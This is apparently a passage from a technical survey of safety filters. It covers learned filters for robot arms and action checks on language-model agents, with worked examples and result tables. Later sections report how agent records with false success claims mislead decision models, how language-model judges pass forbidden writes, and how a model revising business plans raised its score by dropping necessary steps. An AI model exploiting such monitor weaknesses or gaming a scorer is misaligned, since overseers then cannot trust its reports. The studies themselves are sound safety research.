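The shields in the previous section need a list of states and what can follow each one. Nobody can write such a list for a robot arm that lifts an open bag of sweets and sees it only through cameras. *Latent safety filters* learn from recordings instead. A world model predicts what an action will do, and a learned evaluator estimates whether the robot could still avoid a failure afterwards. Two earlier methods also used learned estimates of danger, one as a penalty during training and the other to limit the available actions.

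### Intrinsic fear and safety critics

Deep Q-networks (DQNs), agents that choose actions by learned Q-values, tend to repeat disasters they had learned to avoid. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) explains that an agent that avoids disasters stops collecting examples of them, so its network gradually forgets that they are bad. In one of the paper's toy games, the reward rises with the player's height on a hill, and the player dies by walking off the edge. A DQN quickly learned to stop short of the edge, but with further training it came to walk uphill every time.

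Their remedy, *intrinsic fear*, adds a second network F, which estimates the probability that a state leads to a catastrophe within k steps. After each catastrophe, the k states before it go into a permanent store of dangerous states, and the earlier states of that episode go into a store of safe ones. F trains on equal numbers from both stores, so it keeps seeing dangers that the agent no longer meets. The training target for Q(s, a) becomes

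r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′),

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Entering a dangerous state therefore costs up to λ.

On the hill, every agent with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. When the task was to balance a pole on a cart, F with a small k sometimes detected danger only in the last five moves before a fall, too late for the agent to recover. Lipton and colleagues therefore set k to 20 for that task.

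A large enough reward can outweigh the fear penalty, as it can any finite penalty. In the Atari game Seaquest, agents with intrinsic fear scored higher than ordinary DQNs but lost lives about as often. Lipton and colleagues suggest that these agents may have found a strategy that trades lives for points.

Intrinsic fear only shapes training, so nothing checks the trained agent's actions. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) also used the danger estimate to restrict which actions the agent can choose. Its method, SQRL, trains a *safety critic* to estimate the probability that an action in a given state will eventually lead to failure. The critic then masks actions for which this probability is too high, so later policies cannot choose them even if their expected reward is high. In simulation, SQRL led to far fewer failures during learning than earlier methods. The paper leaves open how to handle states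 unlike the critic's training data, which became a central problem for later filters.

### How a latent safety filter works

Some failures are easy to recognise in a picture but hard to define with a formula, such as sweets spilling from a bag. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, build a filter for such failures in four steps:

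1. They record the robot acting, including some failures, and label the images that show a failure.
2. A world model learns to encode each image as a latent state z and to predict the next latent state f(z, a).
3. A classifier learns a *margin* ℓ(z) from the labels. The margin is positive for safe states and negative for failures.
4. Reinforcement learning inside the frozen world model finds V(z), the best worst-case margin that the robot can still achieve from z, and a fallback policy that tries to achieve it.

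While the robot runs, the filter predicts the state the proposed action would lead to. If V of that state is above a threshold ε, the robot executes the action. Otherwise it executes the fallback's action. The filter is therefore a one-step gate, but V accounts for later steps as well.

V satisfies the *safety Bellman equation*:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(f(z, a)) }.

The first term is the margin now, and the second is the best that the robot can do from the next state onwards. An ordinary value function adds up rewards, so later successes can make up for a spill. Here the minimum keeps the worst moment, and nothing afterwards can raise it. Balogh's grade g* has the same structure, but it assumes the worst possible next state, whereas V uses the predicted one, or an average if the predictions are random. In training, Nakamura and colleagues use a discounted version:

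V(z) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(f(z, a)) }.

Suppose that a bag can be in three states and γ is 0.9.

| State | Margin ℓ | Where the actions lead | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held | 1 | A gentle lift leads to Held, a yank to Tipping | 1 |
| Tipping | 0.6 | Every action leads to Spilled | −0.84 |
| Spilled | −1 | Every action leads to Spilled | −1 |

For Tipping, V is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.84. For Held, the best action is the gentle lift, so V(Held) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × V(Held), which gives V(Held) = 1. Without the discount, any number from −1 to 1 would satisfy the equation for Held, so training would have no unique solution to converge to.

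Suppose a policy proposes the yank. Nothing has spilled in the Tipping state, so a gate that used only the classifier would compute a margin of 0.6 and allow it. The filter uses V(Tipping), which is −0.84, so it blocks the yank and has the robot lift gently instead. If the robot could still level a tipping bag, V(Tipping) would be 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.6, and a filter with a threshold of 0.3 would allow the yank.

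### Blocks and sweets

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle, where they could compute the correct answer. They started the car from 250 states in which a perfect controller could keep it safe. The fallback learned from images kept the car safe in 240 of these cases, and a fallback trained on the car's true position and dynamics kept it safe in 246.

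In a harder simulation, an arm has to lift a green block from between two red ones. It may touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one recorded failure, V turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, but the classifier detected the failure only at step 28, when they had fallen.

The researchers then compared the filter with an SQRL-style safety critic that used the same world model and classifier. They ran each controller from the same 50 starting positions.

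| Controller | Lifted the block safely | Knocked over a red block | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Safety critic, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Safety critic, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The policy still knocked blocks over in more than a third of the runs, even though it had been penalized for this during training. With 50 runs each, the difference between the filter's 10 accidents and the looser critic's 14 could be due to chance. The difference is much clearer at the stricter limit, where the critic prevented most of the work but few of the accidents.

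Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 episodes of a physical robot arm with an open bag of Skittles. In 1,000 the arm moved at random, in 150 it lifted the bag without spilling, and in 150 it spilled Skittles. To get a policy that reliably spills, they trained one on demonstrations of lifting the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed so that nothing could fall out. With an open bag, this policy spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 attempts without the filter and in 4 with it. Three of those 4 spills were of a single Skittle. A well-trained policy spilled one Skittle in 15 attempts both with and without the filter, so the filter did not impede good behaviour.

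The filter also prevented spills from Skittles bags of other colours and on a table covered with a black cloth. It failed on bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's, which are stiffer, although it began to intervene before the Classic bag spilled. Nakamura and colleagues think the encoder represented the new bags as similar to the old ones, but the predictor had no data on how a stiffer bag moves.

### When the model imagines an escape

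Gaps in the training data can make a filter too cautious. When Nakamura and colleagues trained the car's world model without any right turns, the filter classed states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle. Other gaps can make a filter not cautious enough. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on pictures of a car with two forbidden areas, but the pictures never showed it entering one of them. In the model's predictions, a car driving into that area suddenly reappeared in a safe place.

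In the bag example, the equivalent error is an imagined action that leads from Tipping back to Held, although no real action does. V(Tipping) is then 0.6, as if the robot could level the bag, so the filter allows the yank. Because the equation takes the maximum over actions, one false transition is enough to make a state look safe when failure is unavoidable. The fallback is also wrong because it has learned to rely on that transition. Training V and the fallback therefore exploits errors in the world model, much as a goal-seeking planner does.

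The remedy, UNISafe, treats a predicted transition as a failure when the prediction is unreliable:

1. Several networks learn from the same recordings to predict the next latent state. Each predicts an average and a spread.
2. UNISafe computes their disagreement u, which is the entropy of the pooled predictions minus the average entropy of the individual ones. Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is.
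3. Held-out recordings determine a threshold η for the disagreement.
4. The margin of an imagined state becomes the smaller of ℓ(z) and κ(η − u), where κ is a positive constant. A disagreement above η makes the margin negative, like a known failure.

The quantity u separates a lack of training data from ordinary randomness. It is zero when all the networks predict the same wide spread, for example because sweets bounce unpredictably, since the two entropies are then equal. It is large when each network confidently predicts a different state.

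Suppose κ and η are both 1 and the false escape from Tipping to Held has a disagreement of 1.5. The margin on arrival is then −0.5 instead of 1. V(Tipping) falls to 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.39, so the filter again blocks the yank.

Conformal prediction uses held-out data to set the threshold η so that, with a chosen probability, all but a small share of the transitions in a new recording of the same kind stay below it. This limits false alarms on familiar transitions. It doesn't guarantee that the filter catches any minimum share of unfamiliar ones, because there are no examples of them to calibrate on.

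Seo and colleagues measured that share for a simulated car whose 1,000 training recordings never entered the forbidden area. UNISafe classified 95% of the unsafe states correctly, compared with 87% for a novelty score computed from the state and the action, and 56% for one computed from the state alone. The state-only score failed because a falsely imagined state looks familiar, as in Tian and colleagues' experiments. Raising the threshold by 0.3 cut UNISafe's share from 95% to 43%.

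In a second simulation, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block landed on the bottom one. The table shows the results from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with the variance of the predictions as u | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

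UNISafe cut failures by a third compared with the plain filter, but it replaced five times as many actions. Using simple variance as u (last row) prevented slightly more failures but left over a quarter of the tasks unfinished. Seo and colleagues attribute the unfinished tasks to variance mixing ordinary randomness with a lack of data.

The researchers also tested UNISafe on a physical arm that played Jenga, a game where players pull blocks from a tower and place them on top. Only 90 of the 720 training recordings showed a failure, so the data lacked most of the ways the tower can collapse. UNISafe still let a person steering the arm make the careful tilting movements the game requires, but it corrected erratic ones. When the researchers replayed 50 recorded collapses as if a policy had proposed them, fewer towers fell with UNISafe than with the plain filter.

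Like Bakshi and Bose's reward models, however, the networks can all agree on a wrong prediction.

### Adjusting caution to observed errors

*When World Models Lie*, a September preprint (Cao and Bansal, 2026), demonstrates this weakness with a simulated car. Cao and Bansal trained a world model on 1,500 recordings of the car, then added a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast. When the car entered the patch, UNISafe's disagreement score did not noticeably change because the networks all predicted the old speed, and the car hit an obstacle.

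Cao and Bansal instead measure how wrong the model has recently been. Their filter keeps V and the world model frozen and does the following at every step:

1. It encodes the new camera image as z and computes the error e = ‖z − ẑ‖, the distance from the state it had predicted.
2. It uses the errors so far to choose a radius q.
3. It predicts the result of the proposed action and searches all latent states within q of that prediction for the one with the lowest V.
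4. It allows the action only if this lowest value is above the threshold.

Suppose the predicted state has a V of 0.5, V falls by 0.2 per unit of distance in the worst direction, and the threshold is 0.15. With a radius of 0.5, the lowest V is 0.4 and the robot proceeds, but with a radius of 2, the lowest V is 0.1 and the fallback takes over.

*Adaptive conformal inference* sets the radius, q. The designers choose the share α of steps at which the error may exceed q, for example 20%. The filter starts with q at roughly the 80th percentile of past errors and adjusts the percentile after every step. With the step size in the paper, an error larger than q raises the percentile by 4 points, to the 84th, and an error within q lowers it by 1 point. Four errors within q therefore offset one larger error, which keeps the long-run share of errors above q near 20%. A separate calibration sets a maximum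 for q, because a very large radius would include latent states that correspond to nothing physical.

A prediction's error is its distance from the real outcome, which is unknown until the robot acts, so the filter judges each proposed action by the errors of earlier predictions. This was enough on the slippery patch, because the error rose as soon as the car entered the zone, while there was still room to steer away. The method can't help if the first wrong prediction leads to harm. At the start of an episode, when there are no earlier errors, the filter uses the maximum radius.

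Cao and Bansal tested four filters on a physical arm that uses a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, replaying recorded throws for a total of 480 runs. A failed throw counted as rescued if the filter kept the tomato from landing outside the bin. All four filters rescued many ordinary failures. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, only UNISafe and the new filter rescued many throws, because the jerk was also unfamiliar to UNISafe's networks. When the filters received camera images that were ten steps old, about two-thirds of a second, the best of the other three rescued half as many throws as the new one. Old images look normal, so the outputs of UNISafe's networks mostly agreed. The new filter's extra search raised the computing time per step from about 18 to 40 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a robot that acts 15 times a second.

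The accompanying guarantee is weak. With the settings from the tomato test, the probability is at least 75% that the error exceeds the radius in at most 45% of the steps plus 17 more. For 100 steps, the limit is 62. The guarantee covers prediction errors, not failures, and assumes that the robot's movements resemble those in the calibration data. Cao and Bansal point out that the filter's own interventions can break this assumption.

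### What the fallback does next

The fallback in all these filters picks the action with the highest predicted V, regardless of the task, and takes over only at the last moment. Nakamura and colleagues suggest searching the safe actions for one that fits the policy's task, but they did not test this.

After a fallback takes control, the original policy may have trouble resuming the task. In a simulation by Cao and Bansal, an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. Their fallback pulled the arm away from the vase, sometimes to a position from which the original policy had not learned to continue, so some episodes ended in neither success nor failure. UNISafe left even more episodes unfinished when the model's timing or images were wrong. It kept classing the situation as unfamiliar, so the fallback kept intervening and the arm stalled. However, it also had the fewest failures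 under these conditions. Cao and Bansal argue that an unfinished task is less serious than a toppled vase, since the robot can try again.

A fallback can also be a simple fixed rule, such as braking. In the November 2026 preprint *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian use braking to protect a ball that a planner steers through a maze. They call a state recoverable if braking from it avoids every wall and obstacle and ends in a state where the ball can safely remain. Braking for one step in a recoverable state leads to another recoverable state, so the filter can block any number of actions in a row. This holds only if the brakes work as assumed. In all 2,500 simulated stops they checked, the ball came to rest and touched nothing afterwards.

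This requirement is stricter than a positive V. A car that is too close to a wall to stop but could still swerve has a positive V, because some sequence of actions avoids the crash. If braking is the only fallback, however, the fallback can't prevent the crash. A more capable fallback therefore lets a filter permit more actions, but is harder to verify.

### One latent state, one decision

An encoder can leave out a distinction that matters for safety, as Balogh's role descriptions did. If two scenes have the same latent state but an action is harmful in only one of them, the filter gives the same result for both, so it either allows the harmful action or blocks the harmless one.

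Mootz and colleagues built a test around this problem. A block sits at a random place in the maze. The encoder receives camera images and the ball's position and speed, but only the images show the block. An action counts as a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards.

To measure what share of safe actions a filter must refuse because of its encoder, Mootz and colleagues sort recorded actions into *cells* with similar latent states and similar movements. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard. Suppose 100 safe actions fall into three cells. The first contains 50 safe actions and no hazards, the second contains 30 safe actions and one hazard, and the third contains 20 safe actions and 19 hazards. The overlap is 50%. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard has to refuse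 every action in the second and third cells, including half of all the safe actions. Mootz and colleagues prove that no such filter can refuse a smaller share of safe actions than the overlap.

Real filters can make finer distinctions than cells, so the researchers also trained a classifier on each encoder. They set its threshold so that it should accept a hazard with a probability of at most 2%. They compared three designs:

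- Planner's encoder: the encoder learns only to predict future states, and the filter uses its output.
- Joint encoder: one encoder learns to predict both future states and the safety labels.
- Separate encoder: the planner keeps its own encoder, and the filter gets a second one that learns only from the safety labels.

| | Planner's encoder | Joint encoder | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
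| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Hazards caused by the block that the filter accepted | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Episodes ending in a collision | 4% | 1% | 7% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 48% of its episodes ended in a collision. The separate encoder therefore prevented most collisions without reducing the number of goals reached. With the other two encoders, the planner had not reached the goal after 60 actions in most episodes. Collision rates were lower with those encoders partly because the ball spent much of its time braking.

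Mootz and colleagues explained the difference by testing the filters on 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in where the block is, so that the same action is hazardous in one and safe in the other. The filter with the planner's encoder gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair. The filter with the joint encoder was right about both scenes in 10% of the pairs, and the one with the separate encoder in 86%. Adding safety labels to the world model's training was not enough to make it retain information about the block.

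All three filters accepted about 2% of hazards overall, as intended, but the one using the planner's encoder accepted 15% of the hazards caused by the block. The calibration limits only the average over all hazards, most of which involve walls, so a filter can meet the limit while missing a much larger share of one kind of hazard.

The separate encoder's advantage depends on how strict the filter is. When the permitted miss rate was 20% instead of 2%, all three filters refused about 4% of safe actions. The comparison also covers only one maze and one world model. The researchers calibrated the filters on random actions, but a planner proposes different ones, so the 2% limit may not hold for them. Mootz and colleagues leave this to future work.

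### Constraints that change at run time

The filters described so far fix the definition of failure before training, so someone has to train a new V if the owner of a cleaning robot later wants it to keep crumbs out of a different corner. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the user show the robot a picture of what to avoid.

The picture is encoded by the world model as a latent state c, and the margin becomes

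ℓ(z; c) = −similarity(P(z), P(c)).

The similarity lies between −1 and 1, and the margin falls as the current scene becomes more like the forbidden one. P is a small network that picks out the features relevant to the failure, such as where the objects are. During training, the method repeatedly draws a random image from the recordings and treats it as the forbidden scene. V(z; c) learns to handle many constraints this way, so the user can choose a new c after training without changing any network.

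The filter also needs a threshold for how similar two images must be to count as the same failure. Users supply pairs of images that they regard as showing the same failure, and conformal prediction sets the threshold so that the filter recognises a chosen share of such pairs. In a car simulation, the researchers calibrated the same trained filter for forbidden circles with radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres. The car's closest approach to the centre averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres respectively.

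This flexibility reduced accuracy only slightly. Across 50 forbidden places, AnySafe averaged 94.2% accuracy on safe and unsafe states, compared with 96.5% for a filter trained and tested on a single place. Without P, accuracy dropped to 75.5%, because the world model's own measure of similarity does not match what matters for the constraint.

Agrawal and colleagues compared AnySafe with three fixed filters, each trained to protect one region, on a physical arm that sweeps chocolates across a table. When the picture of the forbidden outcome showed chocolates between two of these regions, only AnySafe detected the danger.

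The calibration covers only the similarity measure, so errors in V can still let the robot get too close. Training P also required labels for object positions in 300 episodes. AnySafe works only with pictures that resemble the world model's training images, so a robot whose recordings contain no broken glass can't reliably learn to avoid it from a photograph.

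## Action checks in language-model agents

A language-model agent that operates software reads a goal, the history of the task and the latest page or tool output, then writes its next action as text, such as a click, a shell command or a message to a customer. The program around the model executes that text. In an action check, an evaluator scores the action, either alone or together with a prediction of its result, before the program runs it.

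Most actions a language-model agent takes only read information. If the agent opens the wrong page, it loses a step and can go back. Actions that change something, such as buying an item or cancelling a reservation, are harder to undo, so checking them matters most. The evaluator is often a language model too, and much of the text it reads was written by the agent, which causes several of the failures described below.

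### Predicting a page before clicking

Tree search is awkward on a live website because the agent would have to try an action, look at the result and go back, and some actions, such as submitting an order, cannot be undone. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) introduced WebDreamer, which replaces the trial with a prediction. A language model describes what would happen after each candidate action, and a language model then scores how far each described outcome advances the task. The agent executes the highest-scoring action, looks at the real page that results and repeats the process from there.

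An agent asked to buy a blue kettle may reach a page with the buttons "Add to basket" and "Choose colour". The world model predicts that the first button would put a white kettle in the basket and that the second would open a list of colours. The evaluator can then rank the second higher before the agent presses either.

On three benchmarks, WebDreamer did substantially better than agents without planning. It was competitive with tree search and four to five times as efficient. Dreamer-7B, a smaller world model trained on 3.1 million synthetic examples of web use, performed about as well as GPT-4o, then a leading general model.

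### Teaching a verifier what mistakes look like

An evaluator can also score actions without predicting their results. Singhi, Bialas and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice, Act Once*, do this for agents in household simulators, which choose actions such as "navigate to the table" or "pick up the apple". At each step, their method, VegAS, works as follows:

1. The policy samples 16 candidate actions, each with a short written explanation.
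2. A second language model, the verifier, examines every candidate five times. Each time it reasons in writing and ends with "yes" or "no".
3. The candidate's score is its share of "yes" verdicts.
4. The agent executes the candidate with the highest score.

| Benchmark | Policy alone | With untrained verifier | With trained verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangR, 800 instructions | 65% | 64% | 71% |
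| EB-ALFRED, 300 instructions | 44% | 44% | 49% |

Singhi and colleagues built their policy from a general model, and using that same model as a verifier without further training brought no gain. The available recordings contained only successes, so the researchers had a stronger model write a failed version of each one, in which the agent might fetch an apple instead of a banana or switch on a microwave without opening it first. A verifier trained on both the successes and the failures also raised the success rate of a policy about 20 times its size from 30% to 38%, although the verifier had not been trained with that policy.

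Selection could help here, unlike with the nearly identical movements that Cosmos Policy sampled. At least one of ten candidates was correct 89% of the time, though another language model judged correctness.

Removing the camera image from the verifier's input barely changed the success rate, which stayed at 71% on LangR and fell from 49% to 47.5% on EB-ALFRED. Singhi and colleagues suggest this is because the policy's written explanations already describe the scene. If so, the verifier depends on the agent's own account, and an error in that account can mislead it.

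### When the record contradicts the screen

*Claim Laundering* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) studies this problem in *decision models*, which are fast models that choose one option from a list, such as "continue", "stop" or "buy now", in a single pass. Their input includes the latest observation and the agent's record of its earlier steps. If a click fails silently, the record may still describe it as a success.

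The researchers built versions of the same situation that differed only in the observation, the logged action or an explicit claim of success. They used descriptions of real Android screens, a text-based household (ALFWorld) and a simulated shop (WebShop). When a step had failed but was recorded as a success, the four models tested in all three domains still stopped, moved on or bought in 53% to 100% of cases. In one phone example, the screen showed the Wi-Fi switch as off, but the record included a claim that the agent had turned it on. The model gave stopping a probability of 0.65.

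Such false records also arise without anyone planting them. A 9-billion-parameter model summarised 200 failed steps, with the screens before and after each step in its input, and described 78 of them as successful.

The models' activations contained more accurate information about whether a step had succeeded than their answers did. On phone screens whose records all claimed success, the models' own scores ordered 51% to 61% of pairs of failed and successful steps correctly, compared with 74% to 79% for a linear readout of the activations. To find where in the model the record starts to outweigh the screen, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues copied activations between paired runs of a 32-layer model. By layer 24, the activations carried 60% of the screen's effect on the decision but only 25% of the claim's effect, so most of the claim's influence came from the last layers.

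EVI-GATE reads a middle layer of the model. It acts only when the model proposes a commitment, which means stopping, moving on or buying. If the readout's estimate that the last step worked is below a threshold, the gate blocks the commitment and the agent takes the most probable other option. Deleting the record is simpler, but it makes the model lose track of what it has already done, and on phone tasks it blocked 93% of correct completions.

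### Good judgement or just a pause

Even a random veto can help, because an agent that has to try again will fix some failures by accident. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues therefore compared EVI-GATE with random vetoes issued at about the same rate. To get enough failures, they made 30% of the relevant actions fail silently in ALFWorld and WebShop. In a text-based phone simulator, the decisive tap failed 40% of the time on the first attempt.

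| Success rate of the live agent | Phone simulator | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 77.2% | 42.5% | 8.5% |
| Random vetoes | 77.6% | 58.2% | 4.5% |
| EVI-GATE, fitted on the offline pairs | not tested | 58.2% | 2.5% |
| EVI-GATE, fitted on states from the target environment | 82.4% | 61.2% | 13.5% |
| Asking the decision model whether the step worked | 83.2% | 61.2% | 7.0% |

In ALFWorld, random vetoes gave an improvement of 15.7 points and the gate gave 18.7, a difference that was not statistically significant. About 80% of the steps that the gate checked had failed, so trying again was usually right. In WebShop, random vetoes halved the success rate while the gate raised it, so the gate's choice of which purchases to refuse mattered.

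The gate fitted on the offline pairs blocked 95% of purchases in WebShop. Those pairs were neatly constructed, whereas the live agent wrote a thought at every step and visited pages in different orders, so its states were out of distribution for the gate. Refitting the gate on 480 states from the same agent's attempts at 300 other shopping goals raised success from 2.5% to 13.5%. In ALFWorld, 148 states from 100 training games were enough. Bakshi and Bose's drawer robot had also improved most when its evaluator was trained on the planner's own behaviour. Labelling the states took no extra work, because the software records whether an option is selected or a command had an effect.

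How the agent responds to a refusal limits what even a good gate can achieve. The WebShop agent made 46 purchases with the gate and 78 without it. The success rates over 200 goals correspond to 27 correct purchases with the gate and 17 without it, so the gate made purchases far more reliable. But after a refusal, the agent often kept browsing the shop instead of selecting the missing option. The researchers injected the silent failures in all three live tests, so it is unknown how often such failures mislead agents in ordinary use.

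### Writes that should not have happened

EVI-GATE estimates whether the previous step worked. A check at the *commit boundary* instead assesses whether the agent should change any data at all. Im (2026) tested such checks in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, a November preprint, using tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and shop customers under written policies. A *premature commitment* occurs when the agent changes data in a task where it should have changed nothing, such as by cancelling a ticket when the airline's rules forbid it.

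Without gates, agents based on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini made premature commitments in 60 of 540 episodes. Of these, 58 were among the 300 airline episodes and two among the 240 shop episodes. Im then added three gates, one after another:

- Verification: a language model examines the evidence for a proposed write. If it objects, the program records the objection but still executes the write.
- Correction: the agent receives the objection and may redraft the write up to twice. The last draft goes through even if the verifier still objects.
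- Safe termination: if the last draft fails as well, the program blocks the write and ends the episode.

Only the third gate can block a write, and it did so in 15 of 540 episodes. Im compared matched episodes with no gates and with all three. Premature commitments disappeared with the gates in 21 pairs and appeared in 15, and no change was significant for either model in either domain. Some changes happen by chance, since 14 of 50 airline tasks switched between success and failure when Im ran them with the standard agent and again with the gates installed but turned off.

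In the shop, the gates may have made GPT-4.1 perform worse. In 17 pairs of matched episodes, the agent correctly wrote or refrained from writing only without the gates, and in four pairs it did so only with them. This difference was also not significant after correction for the number of tests.

Im traced two of the harmful refusals to the verifier's input. To save space, the program gave the verifier only the latest 20 messages, cut each to 800 characters, and kept only eight messages if the total was still too long. In one episode, the order's status appeared at character 950 of a tool result, so the verifier never received it and kept rejecting a valid change because it could not confirm the status. In the other, the customer's authentication was missing from the input. About 59% of tool results in the shop exceeded 800 characters, compared with 28% at the airline. Im did not measure how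 much of the overall result this fault explains, so the study is better evidence about these particular gates than about checks before writes in general.

### Why the judges missed the forbidden writes

Companies often have a language model read finished conversations and judge whether the agent did well. Two people labelled 120 of Im's episodes without seeing any automatic verdict. They confirmed 11 premature commitments and found 55 episodes correct in every respect. Im then gave the full transcripts to three judges.

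| Judge | Premature commitments passed, of 11 | Correct episodes failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Rule comparing expected and actual writes | 0 | 2 |

When an agent makes a forbidden cancellation, a judge without the policy sees little sign of a violation, because the customer asked for the cancellation and the conversation ended politely. But missing information doesn't fully explain the judges' errors. Providing the policy did not help the two weaker models, and it made the strongest one reject most episodes, good and bad. A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. In the main experiment, the GPT-4.1-mini judge gave the same verdict twice in 98% of episodes but agreed with the benchmark's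 own scoring in only 56%.

*GroundEval* (2026) reports a similar failure. An agent denied that a colleague had created a page, without opening the document that proved otherwise. Two judges that received only the question and the fluent answer scored it 0.90 and 0.85.

The rule in the last row uses no language model. It compares whether the task called for a write with whether one occurred. The benchmark specifies whether a write is expected, but a company would have to specify this in advance, which is difficult when the same request is permissible for one ticket and not for another. The rule also ignores the content and timing of writes, so it missed 25 labelled episodes in which the agent made an expected write with the wrong details or at the wrong time.

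### A signal that reverses its meaning

Checking every action takes a lot of computation. VegAS makes 96 model calls per step with the settings above. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), an October preprint on coding agents, reduces the computation by scoring the first proposed action and using that score to decide whether to generate alternatives. Many other systems use the agent's uncertainty to trigger extra computation, on the assumption that it helps most when the agent is uncertain.

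Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning*. They measured uncertainty as *token entropy*, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words. They also measured how much the agent gained from extra computation, such as simulating several continuations before acting. The table gives the correlation between token entropy and this gain for four of their six environments.

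| Environment | Qwen3 | Phi-3.5 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several sources) | −0.33 | +0.18 | −0.35 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | −0.12 | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| APPS (programming) | +0.32 | −0.02 | −0.25 |
| WebShop | +0.13 | +0.34 | +0.29 |

Li and colleagues explain the reversals by two kinds of uncertain state. A shopping agent may hesitate between three suitable pairs of shoes, and comparing them helps. Or it may hesitate because it hasn't yet opened the page with the sizes. Simulated continuations then start from the same ignorance and can make a bad guess look well supported. If p is the share of states of the second kind, the overall correlation is roughly

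β − (α + β)p,

where β is the strength of the positive relationship in the first kind and α the strength of the negative one in the second. With both at 0.4, the correlation is +0.2 when a quarter of the states lack information and −0.2 when three-quarters do. The share depends on what the model already knows, which is why changing the model can flip the sign on an unchanged task.

A gate with the wrong sign applies computation where it does harm. Li and colleagues trained a gate for each environment, then reversed the sign of every weight. The success rate fell from 95% to 58% on HotpotQA, from 50% to 13% on FEVER and from 44% to 21% on WebShop. In the other three environments, it fell by less than three percentage points.

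Their remedy, DIAL, learns the sign from data. It chooses by coin flip where to test the extra computation, so the sample doesn't favour uncertain states. From each selected state, DIAL runs both the agent's own action and the one chosen with extra computation, and records which does better. A simple classifier then learns which features of a state predict a benefit.

DIAL had the highest success rate among seven gates in 16 of 18 combinations of environment and model. But in Plancraft, a crafting game, its success rate with Qwen3 was 23%, below the 30% the same agent reached without extra computation. The evidence for the explanation is also mixed. When the researchers added the correct evidence to HotpotQA prompts, the correlation rose from −0.04 to +0.31, as predicted. But it also rose, to +0.12, when they withheld evidence, which should have made more states the harmful kind.

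These gates control when an agent does more computation, not which actions are forbidden. A safety gate that treats uncertainty as danger could fail in the same way, because an agent may be unsure which of two harmless replies to send but confident about a forbidden cancellation.

### A plan that scores higher with a step missing

An agent can also raise its score by changing how it describes a plan. Manchuliantsau (2026), in *Win by Silence*, a single-author preprint from July, examines a scorer for business plans written by language models. Each step i has a cost cᵢ and a probability of success pᵢ, and the finished plan is worth V. The scorer works backwards from the end:

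Rᵢ = −cᵢ + pᵢRᵢ₊₁, with V as the value after the last step.

For example, a plan might be to build a prototype, obtain regulatory approval and launch, with a final value of 100. The steps cost 5, 10 and 5 and succeed with probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9. The value from the launch onwards is −5 + 0.9 × 100 = 85. From the approval onwards it is −10 + 0.5 × 85 = 32.5, and the score for the whole plan is −5 + 0.8 × 32.5 = 21.

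If the author deletes the approval step, the prototype leads straight to the launch and the score becomes −5 + 0.8 × 85 = 63. The product needs approval as much as before, but the plan no longer mentions it. In general, deleting step k changes the score by

(p₀ × … × pₖ₋₁) × [cₖ + (1 − pₖ)Rₖ₊₁].

The first term in the square brackets is the cost of the deleted step. The second is the value that the scorer had subtracted because the step might fail. Here the score rises by 0.8 × (10 + 0.5 × 85) = 42. Deleting the step lowers the score only if the rest of the plan is worth less than −cₖ/(1 − pₖ), which is −20 here.

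Manchuliantsau tried all 57 permissible deletions in 26 plans. Of these, 27 raised the score, including at least one in every plan. A language model then revised each plan five times to raise its score. It was allowed to remove steps but was given no hint that this could help. For 21 of the 26 plans, it found a version that scored higher than the original but left some necessary change unexplained.

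A language-model judge with the full context did not solve the problem. It chose the original plan in all 26 pairs when asked which was more complete, but the shortened plan in all 26 when asked which was better.

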